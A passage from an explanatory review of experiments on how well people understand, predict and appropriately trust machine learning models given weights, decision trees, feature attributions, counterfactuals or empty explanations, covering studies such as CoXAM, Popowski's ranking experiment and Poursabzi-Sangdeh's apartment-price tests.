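| Forward | Weights | Approximate calculation | Add up roughly 10 + 80 − 45 + 30, get 75, and predict a rejection |
| Forward | Weights | Estimating by eye | See a lowish income and a high debt, and predict a rejection without calculating |
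| Forward | Rules | Following the branches | Check income against 45, then debt against 12 |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Calculating backwards | Find that she is 3 points short, divide by debt's weight of 3, and lower her debt by 1 |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Adjusting by eye | Remember that debt counts heavily, and lower it until the change feels big enough |
| Counterfactual | Rules | Crossing a threshold | Move her income just past 45 |
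| Counterfactual | Either | Repeating an earlier answer | Raise her income because that is what they did for the previous applicant |

The main experiment had 340 online participants. Each answered 40 forward and 40 counterfactual questions with the help of weights, a tree or a mixture of both. On some questions, they could not see the explanation.

With the tree on the screen, people correctly predicted the network's answer in 79% of cases for mushrooms and 75% for wine, but from memory they managed only 64% for either. People who had weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them. Neither format was better overall. On wine, people working from memory did better with weights (72%) than with a tree (64%), but on mushrooms, with the explanation visible, they did better with a tree (79%) than with weights (66%). The researchers point out that the mushroom data were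 less linear, which suits rules, and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

Rules are harder to recall because the steps depend on each other. To use a tree from memory, a person has to recall the first feature and its threshold, choose a branch, and then do the same at each level below. One student compared a value with 0.56 when he should have used 0.72. If someone recalls each step correctly 80% of the time and the tree has three levels, she gets the whole path right about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Someone who estimates by eye needs to remember less, such as that debt counts against an applicant and roughly how much, and an error about one weight may not change her answer.

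People also get less practice with the lower branches. Every case passes through the top of the tree, but in a balanced tree with three levels, only about a quarter of cases reach any particular question at the bottom. Bin Rawshan's team built this into CoXAM, a computer model of a person using explanations. It contains a standard formula from memory research, in which a memory gets stronger with each use and weaker with time:

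strength = ln(1/√*t*₁ + 1/√*t*₂ + …)

Here *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the times since each use. A threshold used 4 and 25 seconds ago has a strength of ln(0.5 + 0.2), while one used only once, 100 seconds ago, has a strength of ln(0.1). If the strength is below a certain level, the simulated person can't recall the threshold.

People did worse on counterfactual questions. On the wine task, people who had weights changed the network's answer in 44% of attempts, and people who had a tree did so in 27%. On the mushroom task, the formats did not differ significantly. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for forward questions, because random guessing gets half of the forward questions right, while few random changes would flip a prediction. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, though, since Lage and colleagues asked two kinds of yes-or-no question, one about whether a suggestion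 fitted the rules and one about whether a change would make a difference, and people were less accurate on the second kind.

Counterfactual questions are harder than prediction questions because people have to work backwards. Someone can predict Marta's rejection just by seeing that her score is below 80, but to change the result, they have to know how far below it is, choose a feature, and work out how much to change it. None of the 24 students tried to calculate this when the weights were hidden. Participants in the large experiment also received no feedback during the counterfactual questions, so they couldn't correct a mistaken approach.

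The explanations were also partly responsible, because a participant could understand the tree perfectly and still fail. The tree only approximated the network, and the network's prediction didn't always change at the tree's thresholds. The student study told participants to change a feature as little as possible, so those who followed the instructions would stop just past a threshold, where the network's prediction might still be the same. In CoXAM's simulations, larger changes worked better, and crossing a threshold worked very badly on the wine data.

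CoXAM also offers a possible reason why people use poor strategies. The simulated person picks the strategy with the highest value, which is the chance of being right minus a penalty for each second the strategy takes. On the wine data, estimating by eye was slightly more accurate than following the branches, but took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.1. If the penalty is one percentage point per second, estimating by eye has the higher value only if it is more than two points more accurate. With rules, the simulated people repeated an earlier answer in about 43% of counterfactual questions because it was fast, even though it was the least accurate strategy.

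The simulated accuracies were close to the real ones, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points for forward questions and 5.5 for counterfactual ones. But the researchers had fitted CoXAM to the same participants' answers, so this isn't a test on new people. They also inferred the 340 participants' strategies from the answers rather than observing them, so the 43% is an estimate that depends on CoXAM being right.

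### What people do with feature attributions

The same team also studied local explanations, which explain a single prediction, whereas weights and trees describe the whole model. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared signed feature attributions, like the −20, −15 and +12 in Marta's table, with importance scores, which show only how strongly each feature supported the prediction. For Marta's rejection, the importance scores would be 20 for income, 15 for debt and 0 for years in the job, because her long tenure counted in her favour.

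In interviews with 20 students, everyone who saw signed attributions ended up adding up the bars or at least comparing the biggest ones. Students who saw importance scores used more varied strategies. Some worked out which way each feature pushed the prediction. Others looked for an earlier case with similar values on the important features. A few ignored the values and looked for patterns in the scores, such as predicting one type whenever vinegar taint had a higher score than alcohol. This is a mistake, because each score depends on the feature's value.

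An online experiment with 335 people tested these explanations on wine, forest types and personal incomes. People generally predicted best when they could see signed attributions, which is unsurprising when the bars add up to the answer. On the more informative questions, which came without explanations, people who had practised with either kind of explanation generally did better than people who had never seen one, although the differences were not significant in every comparison. So they had learned something about the model as well as how to read the bars.

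Rawshan's team compared each person's answers with several simulated strategies and chose the closest match. Among people shown importance scores, 22% to 35% best matched a strategy that ignored the scores. Among those who had practised with signed attributions, only 32% to 65% still added up the contributions they remembered when the attribution bars were no longer shown, and the rest relied on a few features. Random answering was the best match for about 14% of all participants.

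Cognitive modelling can help explain why people score as they do in a simulation experiment. A score of 60% could come from someone who misread the explanation or from someone who didn't use it, and these problems need different remedies. The CoAX model matched people's answers more closely than three ordinary machine learning models did. But on a measure that penalises a model for having more adjustable parameters, its lead was small with importance scores or no explanation, and two of the ordinary models did better with signed attributions. Rawshan and colleagues also used simulated people to predict what would happen with more features or more practice, and they present those results as hypotheses for other researchers to test.

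Showing the direction of an effect seems to matter for images too. In *GANterfactual* (2022), non-experts predicted whether a classifier would find pneumonia in each of 12 chest X-rays. They did significantly better after seeing counterfactual images, which are X-rays altered by a program to change the classifier's answer, than after seeing heatmaps. The classifier relied on how cloudy parts of the lung were. Heatmaps marked much the same places whether the lung was cloudy or clear, so they showed which places affected the answer but not how. The counterfactual images showed the lung becoming cloudier or clearer.

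The online experiments on rules, charts, weights and attributions all screened their participants, and some screened out most of them.

| Experiment | People who started | People in the analysis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues (alien rules) | 900 | 367 | 41% |
| Abdul and colleagues (charts, final study) | 1,858 | 398 | 21% |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues (weights or rules) | 640 | 340 | 53% |
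| Rawshan and colleagues (attributions) | 500 | 335 | 67% |

Screening participants makes sense because some online workers rush through tasks to get paid, and someone who can't read a line graph can't help compare two kinds of line graph. But a bank can't screen its customers this way, so people's accuracy with the same explanations would probably be lower among the public than in these experiments. The drop would be largest for the charts, where four out of five people failed the reading test.

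### Models that match an idea people already have

All these experiments varied the explanation. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) instead varied the model and gave people no explanation. They wanted to test an idea from the psychology of chunking, that people can predict even a complicated model if it computes something they already have a concept for.

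Their theory starts from how people build a mental model of a system. A person has to notice what the system responds to, combine those things into one idea, and apply that idea as the system does. The researchers derive one requirement from each step.

A model is available if the concept behind it comes to mind easily when people see what the model does. A ranking of social media posts by likes is available, because likes are visible and people expect them to matter. A ranking by the number of words like "I" and "my" takes only a simple count, but it isn't available because hardly anyone thinks to look for those words.

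A model is compact if people can treat what it does as a single idea. A model that uses several features can still be compact if they belong together, as likes, views and reposts do because they all measure engagement. One ranking in the experiment was not compact because it put well-written posts first if they had more than the median number of likes, and badly written posts first if they had fewer.

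A model is aligned if it applies the concept the way the person would. This is narrower than the usual sense of alignment in AI, which concerns human values and goals. A ranking by likes is no longer aligned if someone adds random noise to the counts. A ranking by how caring posts are is also not aligned if the classifier that rates them is only moderately accurate. The formula at Marta's bank isn't aligned either, because it doesn't follow debt burden.

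The researchers built 25 rankings that covered every combination of passing and failing these criteria, and randomly assigned about 50 people to each, 1,250 in total. The rankings ordered political posts from Twitter/X, which came with their likes, views, replies, reposts and dates. Each participant first saw a feed with very high-ranked posts at the top and very low-ranked posts at the bottom. Participants then answered practice questions with feedback, followed by test questions without it. In each question, they saw two new posts and chose which one the ranking would put higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

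People were right 85% of the time when the ranking met all three criteria and 54% of the time when it failed at least one. The least predictable of the five rankings that met all three was predicted correctly 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the most predictable of the 20 that failed. Meeting only one or two of the criteria had no statistically detectable benefit.

Computational complexity did not explain the difference. Two of the five rankings that passed used ratings from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, one for writing quality and one for how factual a post sounded. A third used a neural network that detects severely toxic language. People could not follow the calculations inside these models, but they can recognise a well-written post. Counts of pronouns or commas are easy to calculate, yet people's predictions of rankings based on them stayed close to chance. Rankings in which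 GPT-4o rated how much a post had to do with time, or with winter, were also hard to predict and failed the criteria.

Part of this result is true almost by definition, since a person who has found the right concept and applies it just as the model does will predict correctly. Less obviously, people often found the concept from a few examples. When asked to describe how the ranking worked, 133 people gave an answer that matched it strongly or completely, and 125 of them were among the roughly 250 who had one of the five predictable rankings. Those with a complete match predicted 97.5% of the test questions correctly, which suggests that for most people the difficulty was finding the concept rather than applying it.

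About half of the people with predictable rankings did not describe the ranking closely but still scored well on average. Many of them had found something correlated with it. In these posts, ranking by replies, reposts or views gave the same order as ranking by likes for every pair the researchers compared, and ranking by non-toxic language agreed with ranking by writing quality for 85% of pairs. Lucky matches also occurred with rankings that failed the criteria. One woman put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although the ranking she was predicting used a ratio of likes, reposts and views. In Baer and colleagues' heatmap experiment, some people who predicted well also could not name the real rule. A good score shows that a person's idea works on the cases tested, but it may not work on different ones.

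People who couldn't find the right explanation often used a familiar one. Among those whose ranking had nothing to do with engagement, 44% believed it did. About half of the wrong descriptions named a single feature, which fits Simon's idea of satisficing. But more than 50 people described adding features after a practice question proved them wrong. They ended up with lists such as views, reposts, date and mentions of Trump or Biden, and rarely said how the items combined. Such a list can be made to fit almost any ranking afterwards, but it is very little help in predicting one. People whose description was completely wrong predicted correctly 55% of the time.

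The three criteria call for different remedies when someone has to explain a model. Failures of availability look easiest to fix, because the explainer can name the concept. Popowski and colleagues suggest that explanations which point to the important features may work in this way. A person who knows that a ranking counts pronouns only has to count them. People might also predict the ranking that reverses at the median number of likes fairly well if they heard it described in a sentence. The experiment didn't test this, since participants had to discover everything for themselves. The claim that all three criteria are necessary therefore applies to learning from examples, and may be too strong for people who receive an explanation. If the model is noisy or uses a concept differently from the person receiving the explanation, naming the concept won't help and may give that person false confidence.

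The experiment also made prediction easier than it would be in ordinary use. The two posts in each question came from opposite ends of the ranking, whereas neighboring posts in a real feed may differ only slightly. All the posts were about politics, which probably made differences in tone easier to see. The session took about 20 minutes and the ranking never changed, while social media users can learn for months but face rankings that change and adapt to each user. The researchers classified the rankings themselves and chose ones that clearly passed or failed the criteria. They say there is no obvious point at which an added feature makes a ranking too complicated, so a designer may not know in advance whether an ordinary product would pass. Nobody has yet shown that the criteria work for loans, hiring or medical advice, and the researchers list hiring and insurance among the areas to test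 next.

People who can predict a model's choices in this experiment wouldn't necessarily notice its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured the two abilities separately in their apartment-price experiments. Someone who knows that a feed puts toxic posts first can predict most of its choices by judging which post is more toxic. She will be wrong where the classifier's judgement differs from hers, and those are the cases in which it may have made a mistake. Popowski's team accept that finding errors often requires knowing what happens inside the model. They give the example of a person who writes about past self-harm to reach others in recovery. Knowing that the feed hides inappropriate posts is little help to her, because she needs to know whether it will classify her post as inappropriate.

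## Experiments comparing how well people think they understand with how well they do

People who read an explanation at work rarely take a test on it, so they can rely only on their own sense of whether they understood it when deciding whether to ask for more. Several researchers have therefore asked people to rate their understanding and then tested it.

### Ratings before and after a test

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who read SHAP explanations. Participants played private lenders on an invented website. They saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. The model was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and used seven features. Every estimate started from 32%, the share of loans in the data that had defaulted, and coloured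 cells showed how far each feature moved it up or down. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the risk by seven percentage points. Participants could also call up new requests or invent their own.

Participants rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 1 meant that they could name the features and what the model predicted, a 4 that they knew which features mattered more, and a 7 that they knew the effect of each value and how the features might interact. Forty participants, recruited through a university, took part over video with a researcher present. Another 107, all crowd workers with degrees, worked alone.

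| When people rated their understanding | With a researcher (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the crowd workers feel that they understood more, but after seeing their test results, they rated their understanding lower than they had at the start. After seeing their results, 63% of the first group and 72% of the crowd workers gave a lower rating than they had after exploring the explanations.

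The test had eight questions. In six, people placed an applicant's risk in one of five ranges, and in the other two they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. They got 2.85 right on average with a researcher present and 2.66 without, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. These scores understate what people had learned about the model, since their typical answer was only about one range away from the correct one, but they had still learned less than they thought.

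In the original experiments on zippers and similar devices, trying to explain was enough to lower people's ratings. The same happened in the group with a researcher, but the crowd workers' ratings hardly changed until they saw their results. The crowd workers had spent about four minutes exploring the explanations and seven writing, compared with ten and eleven in the other group. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only if people put in the effort. However, the groups also differed in other ways, and people may be more modest when a researcher is watching. Whatever the reason, someone reading a bank's letter at home is probably more like the crowd workers, but doesn't get test results that could correct her overconfidence.

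People felt they understood more after seeing the SHAP explanations, but the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations improved their predictions, because everyone had seen them before taking the test.

### From single cases to the whole model

Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest how good explanations of single cases can lead to a wrong picture of the model. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of anything else, then called up more requests and found a case that didn't fit. Some remembered striking combinations, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also played a part. Others saw the effect of having two dependants, assumed it must rise or fall steadily with the number of dependants, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

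All six noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. A SHAP table makes this hard to judge because it has a row for each feature but none for interactions. Under the repaired formula at Marta's bank, long service counts strongly in favour of applicants with small debts. A loan officer who has studied only those applicants may conclude that each year in the job is worth four points for everyone, because their SHAP tables, though correct, don't show which other applicants they apply to. She would then expect an applicant who earns 50, owes 20 and has ten years in the job to score 90 and get a loan. But each year is worth only one point to someone who owes 20, so his real score is 60.

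Participants said they had trouble deciding when to generalise from an unusual case. More training might help, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Chromik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even data scientists accepted the charts from explanation tools without questioning them.

### Conclusions that the explanation doesn't support

People can also read too much into an explanation of a single case. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The scenario was a home health system that predicted whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The system used a simple model, either a decision tree or a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum like the bank's into a probability. Every explanation was therefore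 completely faithful to the model, so people's mistakes could not be due to a poor approximation of it.

Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. A bar chart showed how important each feature was to the model overall. A map showed how one person's result would change if two features changed. A counterfactual sentence gave the smallest change that would reverse the result, such as a lower glucose level and a lower body mass index (BMI). The fourth explanation was the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation with a table of weights.

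For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether the first statement was true or false. The second was about something related that the explanation didn't cover, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". After the counterfactual about glucose and BMI, for instance, the second statement was that these two features had influenced the result most. Judging it true would be the same mistake as taking Marta's counterfactual to mean that debt counted most against her.

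| Explanation | Right about what it contained | Recognised what it didn't contain |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The figures with "about" follow from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Between 61% and roughly 80% of people therefore answered true or false when they had no grounds for either. With three of the four explanations, they did worse than they would have by guessing at random among the three answers. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell only from 72 for the first kind of statement to 67 for the second, while accuracy fell from 64% to under 30%.

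The data from Xuan and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that explanations which are easier to understand are also more misleading, and that people who misread them are overconfident. The counterfactual was harder to understand than the map and the bar chart, and people were significantly better at recognising its limits. But the model itself was the hardest to understand, and people misread it about as often as they misread the map. People who misread an explanation were significantly more confident than people who recognised its limits in two cases, the bar chart and the model itself, but not with the map, which people found easiest to understand.

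The low scores may also have causes other than the explanations. Participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight on average, although it was the right answer four times. The researchers take this as a sign that people were trying, but it could also mean that people don't like to say that a question has no answer. Some participants may also have relied on what they already knew. One statement about the bar chart was that a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart didn't show the direction of any effect, but anyone who has heard that excess weight is linked to diabetes might reasonably answer "true". If these were the causes, the charts would be less to blame, but the problem would be just as serious for a bank or a hospital, because customers and patients also have prior beliefs and dislike leaving questions open.

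People rated the counterfactual explanation the least detailed of the four. They may have recognised its limits more often because they felt something was missing. In a later loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people also reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. If feeling that something is missing makes people more careful, a designer who picks the explanation with the best ratings may remove a useful warning.

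### Explanations with no content

An explanation may feel satisfying even if it explains nothing. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, someone asked people at a library copying machine to let them go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

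*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes the same kind of test with an app that recommended meals. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan a diet for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as the statement that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the app used the details to work out calorie needs and nutritional values, and saw how certain each recommendation was.

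Eight of the ten people with empty explanations agreed that they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of those with real explanations and two of those with none. Real explanations produced stronger agreement: four people with them agreed strongly, while nobody with empty ones did. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each of the groups with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did.

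Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and did no statistical tests, so these numbers can only suggest an effect. The empty text also promised people the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the appearance of an explanation. The researchers also did not test what anyone had understood.

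*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) added such a test, with 189 participants. They chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming their Social Security pension to receive the most money in total. After each of ten practice questions, everyone saw the best answer. One group saw nothing else, another also read text that added no new information, and a third also read text about how the best age depended on the person's circumstances. All three groups then answered ten more questions without help.

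People who had read the useful text made significantly smaller errors than those who had read the empty text, and the empty text was no better than none. Yet people found the two texts equally satisfying. The useful text's advantage over no text was less certain, because the people who read it earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy but their average error was not significantly smaller. The task also used an ordinary pension calculator and text written by researchers, so the result is evidence about satisfaction ratings but not about how well people understand a black box.

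Empty explanations don't always please people. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy if its explanations made little sense to them. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that adding explanations never increased people's trust and decreased it for the most accurate of three classifiers. The difference is probably that people can see when an explanation points to the wrong thing, such as an irrelevant part of a picture, while a sentence about what "the algorithm" needs contains nothing that could look wrong. If so, vague and fluent explanations are the most likely to give people a false sense of understanding.

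### Length and legibility

People don't simply prefer the shortest explanation either. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, 2024), 280 people rated sentences explaining a credit model's decisions. Each sentence mentioned one, two or three features. The simplest had the form "because X, the prediction is P". Others were counterfactuals, and the most complicated described two hypothetical changes that together left the decision the same.

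When the sentences mentioned two or three features, more than 80% of answers about how understandable they were were positive, compared with under 75% for one feature. Two features did slightly better than three. Positive answers about the level of detail kept rising, from about 35% with one feature to 50% with two and 60% with three. People found the plain sentences more understandable with extra features, but the most complicated ones less so. The researchers describe this as a "sweet spot" at medium complexity.

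The peak is shallow, with approval ranging from a little under 70% to about 75% across most of the combinations, and Liedeker and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their longest sentences had only three features, within Cowan's limit of three to five chunks, so the results don't show where people stop being able to follow. The study had no comprehension test, so we don't know whether people best understood the sentences they rated highest. They also found counterfactuals slightly more understandable than plain sentences, the opposite of the ratings in Xuan's experiment. Xuan's team compared a counterfactual sentence with a bar chart, while this study used only sentences, so the format may have mattered more than the kind of explanation.

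In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose a model called CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations), which separates three qualities an explanation can lack. An explanation is legible if people can see its parts clearly, readable if they can take in its content without too much effort, and interpretable if it helps them reason about why the model gave its output. If a printer turned both shades of red on Marta's application form into the same grey, the heatmap would no longer be legible. If it had 50 coloured boxes, it might be legible but not readable. If Marta didn't know that the colours compared her with an average applicant, she could see and remember them all but still misinterpret them.

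In one study, 455 online workers looked at 16 pictures with heatmaps in different colour schemes and judged whether an AI had labelled each picture correctly. They were right 51.4% of the time, hardly better than chance, but their average confidence was 73%. The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness, were as accurate as the others but less confident, and they found the task more tiring. A colour scheme designed for colour-blind people didn't remove these differences.

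Labarta and colleagues consider CUE validated because changing the colours changed how people experienced the explanations, but this is weak support. They used confidence to measure whether people understood a heatmap, although confidence in this experiment was far above accuracy. When nearly everyone is guessing, any benefit from a clearer heatmap is also hard to detect, so the equal scores don't mean that legibility is unimportant. An oddly high share of these workers, about 87%, claimed some experience with explainable AI, which suggests that some answered carelessly or overrated themselves here too.

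### What a satisfaction rating can show

Ratings are the right way to measure how an explanation feels to use. Test scores alone would have missed the extra strain on people with visual impairments. In Xuan's experiment, people better understood the content of the explanations they called easier, so a low rating for ease is a reasonable sign that an explanation needs fixing.

A high rating is harder to interpret. People who give one may have learned how the model works, drawn conclusions the explanation doesn't support, or read nothing of substance. The rating also depends on when researchers ask for it. Chromik's crowd workers lowered theirs after seeing their test results. Trust ratings have a similar weakness. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) examined predictive policing and found that one type of explanation raised people's trust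 ratings in the first of two studies, but no type made their trust more appropriate.

One remedy is to collect the rating after a short test with feedback. In Chromik's study, 85% of participants in the group with a researcher and 69% of the crowd workers agreed that this helped them judge their own understanding. Eiband's team recommend adding a group that reads empty explanations, because researchers otherwise can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given any explanation. Researchers still publish comparisons without such a group. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that people gave higher ratings for understanding and trust when a language model explained an AI's decisions than when they had no explanation. Ratings also rose in Eiband's small experiment, where the explanations were empty.

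## Experiments on overtrust and missed mistakes in decisions

If even empty explanations can raise people's trust, explanations may also lead people to accept advice they should reject. This effect is easy to overlook because people's decisions can improve on average even while they catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer mistakes

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with advice from a model, and the advice is right for 80 of them. She can only lend or refuse, so she decides correctly whenever she rejects wrong advice. Without explanations, she accepts 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, she accepts 95% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice.

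| What the officer does | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 68 | 76 |
| Rejects right advice | 12 | 4 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 10 | 5 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 10 | 15 |
| **Correct decisions** | **78** | **81** |

She now makes three more correct decisions, which the bank would probably call a success. But if it employs her to catch the model's mistakes, she now catches half as many. She has also become worse at telling good advice from bad. The gap between how often she accepts right advice and how often she accepts wrong advice has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 20. Her accuracy has risen only because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice.

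With a less accurate model, the same change in her behaviour would do harm. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, the explanations raise her accuracy only when

0.10 × *p* > 0.25 × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* has to be above about 71%. If the model were right in only 60 cases out of 100, her correct decisions would fall from 71 to 67. An experiment that reports only the accuracy of final decisions may therefore reveal more about how good the model was than about whether the explanations helped anyone judge it.

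### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants to test whether people who can see how a model works are better at spotting its mistakes. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model, the same kind of formula that Marta's bank uses. One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw a black box, but everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the groups'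 estimates for these apartments had to come from how they presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. Each time, they guessed the model's price, saw the actual model price, and gave their own estimate. The last apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, so the two extra bathrooms raised the price by $700,000, nearly as much as the whole floor area. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was far too high.

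People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing the prices it would predict. Yet on the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights of either version stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who used a black-box model. All the groups with a model also overestimated the price compared with a group that had no model.

On ordinary apartments, by contrast, people relied too little on the model. Those with a model did better than those without one, but they would have done better still by copying the price it predicted. People who saw a simple model's weights followed it no more closely than others followed an eight-feature black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

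The third experiment changed the order of events. A thousand people priced all twelve apartments before they knew that they would get any help, and then revised their estimates after seeing the model's prices or those of a supposed human expert. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

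Someone who first guesses $900,000, sees a predicted price of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, so the weight given to it is 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the simple visible model as to the eight-feature black box, and the "human expert" label made no significant difference. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment.

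The researchers had two ideas about why the problem had disappeared. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people could see their guess of the model's price when they made their final estimate. Those who knew the weights had guessed it accurately, so the number they saw was much too high. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate instead. The other idea was information overload, meaning that the numbers in the visible model kept people from noticing the odd layout.

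In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model without having to guess its prices first. About half of them saw a red message whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Besides the earlier three-bathroom apartment, they saw a 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, which added three times as much to the model's price as the floor area did. Without the message, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than those who didn't, as before. People who got the message corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

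Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team take this as support for overload, but the evidence is mixed. They thought of this explanation only after the third experiment, then looked for signs of it in the first two. In those, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's prices and at estimating the real ones, but these results come from ordinary apartments. The number of weights had no strong effect on whether people corrected the model's prices for unusual apartments. In the fourth experiment, people had only two weights to read, fewer than the three to five chunks that Cowan thinks people can hold in mind.

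Two numbers are unlikely to overwhelm anyone, but they may draw attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from the bedrooms, which the two-feature model ignored. They may also make a bad price look justified, because anyone can confirm that three bathrooms at $350,000 each add $1,050,000. A message pointing out the odd layout would help in any of these cases, so the fourth experiment is better evidence that warnings work than of why people need them.

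The weights were very useful to the researchers themselves. They noticed how much the model added to its predicted price for each bathroom and invented apartments that would expose the flaw, which would have been much harder with a black box. But the researchers were looking for the model's weaknesses, while their participants were pricing one apartment after another.

### Arguments for right and wrong answers

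The apartment model was more accurate than the people using it, as were the models in most earlier experiments on decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues argued in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that this makes it hard to tell whether explanations help. In one study they cite, people alone spotted deceptive reviews 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made these people agree with the AI more often would raise their accuracy, even if they learned nothing about when it is wrong.

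The researchers therefore chose tasks and cases in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In two tasks, people judged whether a review of a beer or a book was mostly positive or mostly negative. The AI judged 84% of these reviews correctly, while people in pilot tests judged 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly. The third task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

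The study had 1,626 participants. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported either the AI's answer alone or both possible answers. A third, "adaptive" version showed both sides only when the AI was relatively unsure. For the LSAT, one of the researchers shortened a test-preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong ones.

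On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. With highlights added to explain the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

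These averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The loan officer's figures follow the same pattern, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The LSAT result is worrying because someone had written a plausible argument for every wrong answer, which a language model can now do in seconds.

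The book reviews were an exception, because when the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, and everyone found out after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. If so, a persuasive explanation does the most harm when people can't judge the case themselves.

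The confidence score was hard to beat because it already gave people a good idea of where the mistakes were. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was wrong about eight, and seven of those were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence scores. But the AI was right about the other 18 of those 25, so someone who rejected every low-confidence answer would get only 31 of the 50 right, compared with 42 for someone who accepted every answer. People still had to judge each low-confidence answer themselves. The adaptive highlights made people disagree more with these answers but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. The researchers point out that people may come to doubt an answer without being able to find the right one.

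Participants' opinions of the AI's help were a poor guide to their accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive highlights that a person had chosen found the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### When checking is easier than deciding

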